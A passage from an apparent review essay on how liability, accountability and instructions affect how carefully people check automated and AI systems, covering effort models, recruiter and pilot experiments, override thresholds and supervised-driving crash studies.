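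A harsher penalty is useless once the user's effort reaches its limit. At a failure rate of 1%, effort reaches the limit of 0.4 when the penalty is 800. Raising the penalty further punishes missed failures more harshly without making them rarer. At a failure rate of 0.1%, effort doesn't reach the limit until the penalty is 8,000. So if a heavier fine has no effect in an experiment, the participants may not have cared about it, or they may already have been doing all they could. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a related conclusion from their own model. They find that making the operator of an AI system liable for its mistakes can be desirable only if liability leads the operator to monitor the system.

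Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the problem for employers who pay people to correct an AI's work. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the AI's error rate, p, falls. For more elaborate schemes, their lower bound on pay grows more slowly, but still without limit. Random spot checks of accuracy do not solve the problem, because a worker who accepts all the AI's output will pass nearly all of them.

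That result assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. A legislature can impose penalties, so it avoids the employer's rising costs, but it cannot make people pay more than they own. It would also struggle to justify fining someone ten times as much for the same lapse just because the machine had improved.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, a rational organisation may respond by holding back a better system, doing without human checks, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It adds that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. In the model above, suppose that all the failures of the 0.1% machine fall in a recognisable tenth of cases. The failure rate in those cases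 is 1%, so the user makes an effort of 0.5 there and none elsewhere, and catches half of all failures instead of one in twenty.

Users respond to the failure rate they perceive, which may differ from the true one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants caught more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank if the agent completed a task correctly in between. The liability model in Obidzinski and Oytana's *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022) allows for users who overestimate an algorithm's accuracy. Overestimation can't explain every lapse, though, since the students who had an aid in Skitka's study thought it less reliable than it was and still missed events they could easily have caught.

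### What clarity adds to a penalty

Users also respond to the penalty they expect, and clarity matters most through its effect on that expectation. If drivers think a court has only a one-in-five chance of finding them at fault, a penalty of 1,000 becomes an expected penalty of 200. At a failure rate of 1%, their effort is 0.1 instead of 0.5. A clear duty can raise the chance of being found at fault, but it can also reduce that chance to zero for failures outside the duty, such as one that sets off no takeover request.

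A vague duty can still deter people. Cautious people who don't know exactly what a rule allows may stay well within it. If cautious drivers learn that the car allows them to look away for five seconds, they may start using all five.

A clear duty also makes it possible to penalise poor checking even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an inspector reviews 1% of cases and fines the user 1,000 for skipping a check, with proportionally smaller fines for partial checks. The user's best level of effort is then 0.5, however rarely the machine fails. Such a fine is fair only if the rule specifies what a complete check is. However, the inspector can see only clicks, glances and signatures, and a user can produce all of these without paying attention.

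Yin and colleagues propose a way round this. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of cases and pays a bonus to workers who correct it. A penalty for missing the planted errors would work similarly. If the employer plants errors in an extra 1% of cases and users can't tell them from real ones, a machine with a natural failure rate of 0.1% appears to fail 1.1% of the time, and effort rises from 0.05 to 0.55. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that airport security uses a similar method, inserting fake threats into X-ray images of baggage. Planting errors would be much harder on a motorway, where a planted steering error could kill someone.

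All these figures are illustrative. The values of L and k are invented, and real users do not calculate whether to check the road. The model also leaves out the false alarms that extra checking can cause, the decline in attention over a long watch, pride in one's work, and moral licensing, in which people allow themselves laxer conduct after doing something good. It treats the machine's failure rate as fixed, although liability can change what manufacturers build. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) includes that effect by letting the manufacturer invest in the range of situations that the AI can handle alone.

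### When somebody else could check

People often do less when others could act instead, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Social Agency as a continuum* connects this effect with bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and with social loafing, in which people put less effort into a group task than into the same task alone. The paper suggests that a weaker sense of control may underlie both. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, participants felt less in control when another player could also act, regardless of how many points they lost. This suggests they weren't merely looking for someone to blame, since that should have made the effect stronger after heavy losses.

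Diffusion can also follow from simple calculation. Suppose two people independently check the same output under the 1% failure rate and 1,000 penalty used earlier, and each pays the full penalty if both miss a failure. Each person's effort matters only when the other misses, so each settles at an effort of one third. Together they catch 56% of failures, compared with 50% for one person working alone and 75% for two people if neither reduced their effort. If they split the penalty equally, each person's effort drops to one fifth and the pair catches 36%. A rule that makes two people jointly responsible could therefore be worse than a rule that names one of them.

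Real pairs do better than this. Cymek had people search images for rare targets in a simulated mammogram-reading task, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, neither inspector reduced their effort, and the pairs detected more targets than individuals did, though with more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Simultaneous checks have worked less well. In one study that Cymek reviews, pairs monitoring an automated chemical plant cross-checked no more of its decisions between them than one person did alone.

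The other checker can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the rest received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked first. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of the task but missed five in the last. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Yet both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and rated their effort as high. The experimenters had told the robot's partners that they would need to find defects it had missed, so these students knew their duty and appeared to carry it out, but they still missed more defects than those working alone.

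The study had only 42 students, and its comparison doesn't isolate diffusion of responsibility, because the robot's partners also saw its marks, which could have drawn their attention away from the unmarked parts of the board. The students were already inspecting the whole board, so a duty to do so would have changed little. Hiding the first result from the second checker looks more promising, and the EU AI Act comes close to this by requiring two people to separately verify a biometric identification.

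### Having to justify a decision

A penalty changes the consequences of a mistake, but accountability may also change how people think. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments to find out when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarises their finding that, in most situations, the benefits were greatest when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to justify themselves, and when they did not know their audience's views.

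An earlier experiment helps explain both conditions. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Participants wrote down their private thoughts either before or after committing to a position, and the researchers scored how complex those thoughts were.

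People who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards those views, which takes little thought. Those who did not know the audience's views reasoned in a more complex and self-critical way, apparently because they had to anticipate objections from any direction. Those who had already committed to a position spent most of their effort defending it.

By analogy, a doctor who must justify decisions to a department head known to favour the hospital's AI system can simply accept the system's advice. A radiologist who first hears of an audit after signing a report will probably look for reasons why the report was right. A written duty can at least meet the timing condition, because users know of it before they decide. But the experiment measured how complex people's political opinions were, not how well they detected errors, and a doctor whose reasoning is complex can still make a wrong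 diagnosis.

A clear rule conflicts with the condition that the reviewer's views be unknown. The more exactly a rule specifies what the reviewer wants to see, the easier it is to supply that and stop thinking. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) raises this problem in comparing process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, where they must answer for how it turned out. A driver who watched the road properly but crashed has a good defence under process accountability, while a driver who watched a film and arrived safely has nothing to explain under outcome accountability.

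Most experiments favour process accountability. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more accurately and abandon failing projects more readily. But most of these experiments tested an unclear duty, because participants had to guess what their evaluators considered a good procedure. Organisations usually write their procedures down, and employees can follow them "by the book" even when the procedures are poor.

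Tone may also matter. Patil and colleagues note that participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their reasoning, while some of those under outcome accountability were only offered money for good results. The interview may have made people feel respected, which could explain part of its benefit. Legal duties are usually phrased as demands, such as "you will be required to explain", and these can have the opposite effect if users take them as a sign of distrust.

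Outcome accountability has different weaknesses. It punishes bad luck and rewards good luck, and it can lead people to abandon sound guidance. Patil and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a decision rule that the experimenters had given them. They interpret this as a search for something better, but the same tendency could lead someone supervising a good AI system to override it needlessly. Combining process and outcome accountability may work better than using either alone. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports on a forecasting tournament in which the two appeared to make complementary contributions to performance. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias.

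### Blame and the decision to override

Supervisors who have checked an AI system's advice must still decide whether to follow it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability p that the advice is wrong. Wrongly overriding good advice costs the doctor A, and wrongly following bad advice costs B. The expected cost of overriding is (1 − p)A, and that of following is pB. The doctor should therefore override only when

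p > A/(A + B)

If wrongly overriding the system and wrongly following it are equally bad for the doctor, the doctor will override it when more than 50% sure that it is wrong. If a wrong override is twice as bad, that threshold rises to 67%, and a doctor who is 60% sure that the system is wrong will follow it anyway. If wrongly following is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33%, and a doctor who thinks the system is probably right may still override it. Blame can thus lead to too much deference or too many overrides, depending on which mistake brings more blame.

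Doubling the doctor's costs for both kinds of mistake does not change the threshold for overriding the AI. Harsher liability in general therefore gives doctors no reason to override more or less often, although it may give them a reason to investigate further before deciding. The best threshold for patients reflects the harm each mistake does to them. The doctor's costs also depend on whom courts and jurors blame, which may have little to do with that harm.

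Paperwork can also shift the threshold for overriding. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who must file a report after every override may not override when they should. Suppose a doctor gives each mistake a weight of 100 and the time and trouble of a report a weight of 20. The chance of wrong advice at which overriding becomes worthwhile rises from 50% to 60%, because the doctor has to write the report even when the override is right. Requiring an equally burdensome explanation for accepting advice would bring the threshold back to 50%.

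Like a penalty for missed signals, these changes leave people no better at telling good advice from bad. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make the same point about intelligence analysts judging whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. Three equally skilled analysts can give very different warnings because one fears missing a real programme, another fears raising a false alarm and the third weighs both errors equally. Unless accountability changes what information analysts use or how they process it, it only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

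That exchange is sometimes worth making, for instance when a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan. But if a study counts only how often people catch the machine's mistakes, the exchange could look like better supervision. Gaube and colleagues avoid this problem because their account of effective oversight also covers the risks that human intervention introduces.

This model, too, is only an illustration. It assumes that doctors know p and can foresee how others will judge them, but in practice they have to guess at both. It also includes only two options, although doctors can often order another test or ask a colleague.

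### What a rule can supply

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold. The person needs causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or what follows from it. They need epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it. They need self-control, meaning they can choose an action and carry it through. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

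A clear duty can directly supply part of the epistemic access by telling users what they are supposed to do and when. Whether they can tell that the machine is failing at a given moment depends on the displays, their training and their own expertise. *Looks Fine to Me* raises a particular worry about inexperienced programmers, who can use AI agents to produce code they can't evaluate. A duty to review the code would not give them the skills to evaluate it.

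Penalties and accountability can influence intentions, but they may create the wrong ones. A recruiter who wants to avoid blame may check carefully, or may only make sure that every file is signed. Sterz and colleagues list accountability as something that can both help and harm fitting intentions. They also describe a conflict of roles that arises when the same person has to hire the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the ranking. No penalty on the recruiter would remove that conflict. They note that the EU AI Act contains little that directly addresses intentions, although its penalties strongly encourage compliance.

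Whoever designs the system or runs the organisation has to give the overseer causal power, and the EU AI Act places that duty on them. But giving the overseer more power is not always safer. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study in which participants monitored an autonomous delivery drone, starts from a dilemma. Restricting what overseers can do may prevent crashes, but it also weakens the link between their actions and the outcome, and in extreme cases makes them scapegoats.

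Self-control is the hardest condition for a rule to supply. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. A rule can require that person to be sober and rested. It can also require the employer to shorten the watch or provide breaks, which helped Mackworth's volunteers when urging them to concentrate did not. Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. By their definition, overseers who could not have stayed focused on the screen are not morally responsible for what they missed, even if a court makes them pay for it.

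## Does being held accountable make people check automation more carefully?

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that people think harder about a political question when they expect to defend their answer to someone whose views they don't know. When people use an automated aid, extra thought helps only if it leads them to check the instruments, the file or the original source. Researchers have tested whether accountability has this effect on students, professional pilots and people playing recruiters, with conflicting results.

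### Students and pilots at simulated controls

The most encouraging result comes from a 2000 study in which Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task of the kind described earlier. They made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias, as Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) recount in *Check the box!*. Students who knew beforehand that they would answer for the quality of their decisions verified the aid's advice more often. Those accountable only for how closely they tracked the moving target or how fast they responded did not show the same improvement.

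This difference makes sense because a student who will be judged on tracking has a good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid. Accountability seems to draw attention to whatever the evaluator will ask about, so it helps only if the evaluator asks about something that checking improves. Wilkins suggests that designers could use this deliberately. Nobody can attend to every part of a complex drone system, so an organisation might make its operator accountable specifically for navigation or reconnaissance.

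A second experiment with students also found a benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. However, an aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people many chances to notice that it needs checking, whereas most supervisors oversee systems that fail so rarely that they see little reason to check.

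The research group that ran the flight experiments with students published a study of professional pilots in 1998. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a false indication. The researchers made some of the pilots accountable, which had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

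That second result is only a correlation, because the researchers could decide which pilots to make accountable but not which pilots would feel accountable. Suppose that half of all pilots are careful and double-check 80% of the time, while the rest do so 40% of the time, regardless of what they are told. If three quarters of the careful pilots but only a quarter of the others report feeling accountable, then pilots who feel accountable will double-check 70% of the time and those who don't will do so 50% of the time, even though feeling accountable has no effect on their checking. The influence could also run the other way, since pilots who have just checked everything may feel more accountable because of it. The researchers also made this comparison after the planned one had shown no effect, which makes a chance finding more likely.

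An earlier report from the same group made a similar distinction between being made accountable and feeling accountable. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested two groups of people in a simulated cockpit and reported that automation bias was less common among participants who perceived themselves as accountable. An employer or legislature that makes people accountable can't ensure that they feel accountable.

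When the pilots described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been present. This is a problem for accountability interviews, which depend on such descriptions. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might sincerely report having seen other signs of a fire, and the interviewer would need a recording of the instruments to discover the mistake.

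### Warning recruiters about errors, or telling them that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues tested two instructions that an employer could easily give to recruiters. Of their 93 participants, 90% were full-time students and only ten had any experience of personnel work. Participants imagined working in human resources and used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. They had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, first for head of marketing and then for manager of a psychosocial facility.

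The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could not see these errors on the opening screen. They had to open an applicant's profile, which linked to more detailed pages about education, abilities and personality, and to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

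One group received only basic information about the dashboard. A second group also read how the AI had produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was therefore essential to verify the assessment by "checking all relevant information before decision-making". A third group read the basic information and a passage about Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. These participants read that they were therefore "obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment", that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

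| Average per participant | Basic information | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Total seconds beyond the opening screen, first job | 310 | 231 | 286 |
| Total seconds beyond the opening screen, second job | 344 | 337 | 334 |
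| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

For the first job, the warned group opened significantly more detail pages than the group with basic information (d = 0.67, or about two thirds of a standard deviation). For the second job, the warned group spent more time on the chatbot transcripts (d = 0.63), clicked more, and opened more pages. The group told about its responsibility did not differ significantly from the basic group on any of these measures.

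The evidence for the warning is weaker than these results suggest. Kupfer and colleagues compared three measures at three depths of the dashboard for two jobs, and only four of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference. Three of those four came from the same transcript pages, where anyone who opens more pages will also click more and stay longer. The transcripts also didn't contain the planted errors. The warned participants did not spend more total time beyond the opening screen, so they seem to have looked at more things, each more briefly.

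The warned group also did not choose better applicants, although its members rated their own decisions significantly higher than the basic group did. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. People who opened more detail pages tended to choose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second, but this may be because they were more diligent or more interested.

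The result for responsibility leaves open whether reminding people of their duty makes them check more. For the first job, this group opened about two more detail pages than the basic group, with a 95% confidence interval from about four fewer to eight more. That range includes an effect as large as the warning's, which was about seven pages. Kupfer and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but with about 30 people in each group, a simple comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

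Participants in the responsibility group seem to have read and remembered the instruction about their duty. They agreed more strongly than the other groups that they had checked the dashboard because the GDPR made them responsible, scoring 3.50 on a five-point scale against 2.64 in the basic group. This is weaker evidence of how responsible they felt, because the other groups had read nothing about the GDPR and could hardly give it as their reason. The result also shows how far reported checking can differ from actual checking, since the dashboard recorded no reliable increase.

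The "warning" and "responsibility" instructions were more alike than their labels suggest, because both told people to verify. The warning also gave them a reason to expect mistakes and told them what to look at. The responsibility instruction added a legal basis and the possibility of being questioned. Skitka's second experiment with students, described earlier, showed a similar pattern. Simply ordering people to verify had no reliable effect, but explaining how people go wrong reduced commission errors. A duty may therefore work better if it comes with an explanation of how the system fails.

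Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of responsibility. The first is that accountability for an outcome tends to help less than accountability for a process, as most of the experiments described earlier found. This doesn't fit their study well, because participants were told to expect questions about their reasoning, which is a form of process accountability. The second, more convincing explanation is that people in a laboratory expect the researchers to evaluate them anyway, so the basic group may already have felt responsible.

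The second part of the experiment varied the opening screen. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage left the opening screen sooner, after 106 seconds rather than 181 for the first job, but they checked the deeper pages about as much as the others and chose equally well.

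### An interviewer who never appeared

In earlier experiments, the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure, which made it hard to separate the effect of accountability from obedience. Wilkins therefore ran a study at Arizona State University in which the experimenter acted as an uninformed assistant. Forty-one students took part, but a recording fault left 40 for analysis, 20 in each group.

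The students played a computer game for 16 minutes, running a hospital alongside one run by an automated agent. Each patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon. Students could keep these staff or lend them to the agent, which lent its own about as generously as the students did. The two hospitals were busy at different times, so both could gain from lending.

One group read in the training slides that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview afterwards. The other group heard that a hard drive had failed and that nobody was collecting data, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make the story believable.

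Students who expected the interview lent staff 13.9 times on average, against 9.25 in the other group (d = 1.04). Their automated partner treated more patients, 58.0 against 53.2 (d = 0.85), but the students themselves treated fewer, 79.6 against 82.6 (d = 1.02). The combined total was 137.6 against 135.8, a difference that could be due to chance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), the published version of the study, also reports that accountable participants took longer to decide.

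Wilkins made 11 statistical comparisons, which raises the risk of false positives. The differences in lending and in the students' own scores would remain significant after a strict correction, but the difference in the partner's score would not. Accountability therefore changed behaviour without an authority figure in the room, although the two hospitals together may have been no better off. A student who expects questions about strategy might lend more because generosity is easier to defend than keeping every nurse. The agent gave no false advice for the students to catch, so the study cannot show whether accountability would have made them check its advice more carefully.

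The students' questionnaire answers did not reflect the change. The accountable group reported no more effort or mental demand than the other group. It felt slightly less prepared to justify its decisions, scoring 5.55 out of 7 against 5.95, though this difference could be due to chance. Wilkins suggests that the other group may have felt confident because no data existed to contradict its account. If so, asking people how ready they are to explain themselves is a poor way to measure how accountable they feel.

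### Why the results differ

Timing does not explain why the results differ. Wilkins told participants before they began that they would be questioned, and so did Kupfer and colleagues. Accountability theory predicts the greatest benefit when people are told beforehand, but only Wilkins found a clear change.

The audience may explain part of it. Wilkins promised participants a face-to-face interview with an expert, while Kupfer and colleagues told them only that they would "answer questions", which could have meant filling in another form. Most people would probably prepare more carefully for an expert than for a form. But an audience can also encourage reliance on a machine. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who answer to others for a reported figure may expect those people to value an algorithm's advice.

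These experiments do not show that a more precise duty makes people check automation more. How specific the accountability was explains the differences among Skitka's students better than the differences between experiments. In the flight task, students improved when they expected to be judged on overall performance or accuracy, both of which depended on catching the aid's mistakes. Kupfer's participants also had to answer for the decision itself, and their instruction stated the duty to verify more explicitly, but it had no clear effect. Outside automation, an experiment that compared general with specific standards of accountability found only tentative support for the idea that general standards make people put more effort into a decision.

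Expertise may explain why accountability helped students in the flight task but not professional pilots. Accountability may add little for professionals because they already have reasons to be careful, such as their training, licence and reputation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this. Of the ten studies it discusses that found automation bias, five used a paid online task service to recruit people with no stake or expertise in the judgements they made, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three had experts doing realistic work and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

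But expertise cannot be the whole explanation. Kupfer's participants were mostly students with little at stake, and telling them they were responsible still had no clear effect. Nearly all the pilots in the simulated flights described earlier also shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, even though the work was realistic.

The comparison groups also differed, which may matter as much as what the accountable groups heard. Wilkins told the comparison group that nobody was recording data, so they had less reason to care. Kupfer's basic group sat in a university computer room, knew they were in an experiment, and had a task to finish. A large effect in Wilkins's study may therefore reflect the comparison group's belief that nobody was watching, whereas a small one in Kupfer's may mean that an extra sentence adds little when people already expect an evaluation. Most recruiters,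 doctors and pilots are closer to Kupfer's basic group, because they know that somebody could review their work.

Accountability seems most likely to make people check automation more carefully when they would otherwise have little reason to and when the evaluator will ask about the machine's errors. Neither condition depends much on how precisely the duty is worded. This reading is tentative because it rests on a few small experiments that differ in several ways at once.

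### Evidence from current AI systems

The flight aids in these experiments gave short prompts, while current AI systems produce documents, analyses and programs that take much longer to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Accountability does not remove that extra effort, so an employer might achieve more by making corrections easier.

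Rewards can also change how much people rely on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved the joint performance of people and AI, while static incentives encouraged participants to game the scheme. These results fit the flight experiments, in which students seem to have focused on whatever the experimenter would judge. But people who earn more for good decisions don't necessarily have to explain them, so the study is more about incentives than accountability.

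Accountability looks more helpful in interviews with people in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), participants described checking AI output when their work had to meet professional standards or when they expected to defend a claim to someone outside the business. Several complained that even reasonable-looking answers did not reliably include sources they could retrieve, and some switched to other tools, such as Google, to establish the facts. They treated high-stakes judgements as their own responsibility even when AI had helped with the analysis.

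These participants had to satisfy customers or other outsiders, which may be why accountability mattered more to them than a passage about data protection law did to Kupfer's students. But they were describing their own habits, and the study had no comparison group. Skitka's students and the pilots showed that people can know they should check and still not do it.

The warning that worked best in Kupfer's experiment could be less useful now that many users know AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that awareness of errors in generative AI was high. Many respondents also reported checking its output, for example against other online sources. Most of them would learn nothing new from a general warning that "AI can make mistakes", but a more specific one,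 such as "this system often misses foreign academic titles", might still help them know where to look.

People may also accept responsibility for an AI's mistake without having checked for it. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. After learning that an internal audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, they rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. These ratings measure how people divide blame after a mistake, so they cannot show whether participants would have read the applications more carefully beforehand.

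Counting checks can mislead, because people may check only the advice they dislike. In an earlier experiment by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, Dutch participants tended to follow an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes. An official who behaves this way might open half the files and still miss every case in which the official and the algorithm share a prejudice. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* sets out their follow-up experiment, which makes some participants accountable before they decide, to test whether this weakens the tendency.

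Most of these studies treat accountability as a single thing, although it can involve blame, monitoring or both. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) have registered two experiments that would help distinguish them, in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. Participants forecast demand for products, see an AI forecast and may then revise their own. In the first experiment, some participants learn that they are responsible for the AI's errors, while others learn that a separate analytics team monitors the AI and is responsible for correcting it. The second independently varies who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output.

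The main measure is the weight that people place on the AI's advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

A person who first forecasts sales of 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of 0.75. A low weight can mean that someone rejected a good forecast, so the researchers will also measure the accuracy of the final forecasts. They plan to recruit about 400 people for each experiment, or roughly 80 per group. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations between two groups, which is smaller than any of the significant effects that Kupfer and colleagues found for the warning about errors. The trial is due to run until December 2027.

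## Do drivers watch the road as the rules ask?

Most of the accountability experiments measured whether people checked a machine's output. Driving researchers can also measure whether people who are already watching act in time, because cameras record where drivers look and researchers can present each driver with the same hazard on a test track. The duties are also easy to explain, since drivers must watch the road constantly at Level 2 and take over when asked at Level 3.

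### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 employees of the carmaker Volvo in the driver's seat of a car that steered itself around a test track, following another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. None of them had a job developing automated cars. The researchers told everyone to supervise the car at all times and explained that they could override it by steering or braking. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a dummy car or a bag of rubbish.

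In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and the car avoided the obstacle by itself. In the other two, the car neither braked nor warned of the obstacle, so the 76 drivers had to avoid it themselves. They received much fuller instructions: 16 read a detailed description of their duty to supervise and intervene, and the other 60 attended classroom training, including videos of how they should behave, about a week before the drive. All 76 learned that the car could not handle certain hazards, such as potholes and objects in the lane. A dashboard warning appeared if they looked away too long or too often, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

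The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Some hit the obstacle without touching the wheel.

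A driver in this position can't easily tell whether the car is about to brake or has failed to detect the obstacle, because both look the same until the last moment. The car was about 60 metres and three seconds away when the obstacle came into full view. On a dry road, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver who relied on the brakes had to press the pedal within about 1.9 seconds. A driver who first waited a second to see what the car would do had less than a second left to brake.

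A rule that drivers must watch the road doesn't specify how long they should wait before intervening. A more useful instruction might be to brake whenever the car hasn't begun to slow down by the point where they would normally brake. But drivers would still have to notice when they had reached that point, after half an hour in which the car had braked and steered almost perfectly without them.

Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not show surprise, steer or brake any earlier than drivers who did not. Drivers showed surprise earlier when the obstacle was a dummy car than when it was a bag, but they did not steer any sooner to avoid it.

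The explanation based on expectations is convincing, but some of the evidence for it comes from what drivers said afterwards. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle crashed, and they gave that rating after meeting it. Someone who has just hit an obstacle has an obvious reason to say they were counting on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Other warning signs were staring fixedly at the centre of the road and responding slowly to the reminders. Better watching might have prevented some of the crashes, even though every driver who crashed was looking at the obstacle by the time they hit it.

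The experiments also can't show that the detailed instructions were useless. The 30 drivers with brief instructions had a car that avoided the obstacle by itself, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without that help. All the drivers had a researcher on board as a backup driver, which may have made them feel safer than they would on a public road.

### Promising drivers more or less than the car can do

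If drivers crash because they expect too much of the car, describing it more modestly should help. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested this with 96 people in Virginia in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. Training led some participants to expect a highly capable steering system and others to expect a limited one. The researchers could adjust the system so that its real capability either matched the training or contradicted it.

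Participants drove first on public roads and then on a closed track, where the researchers asked them to send text messages or watch videos during some trials. In the seventh of 12 trials, the car either drifted out of its lane or suddenly came up behind a slow vehicle.

On public roads, drivers given the more favourable training were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of what the car could actually do. But neither the training nor the car's capability affected how quickly drivers responded to the surprise on the track. As in the Volvo experiments, it was easier to change what drivers did with their hands than how soon they reacted. The track was not an entirely fair test of the training, though, because some drivers were reading a text message or watching a video at the researchers' request when the surprise came, and that distraction may have mattered far more than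 the training.

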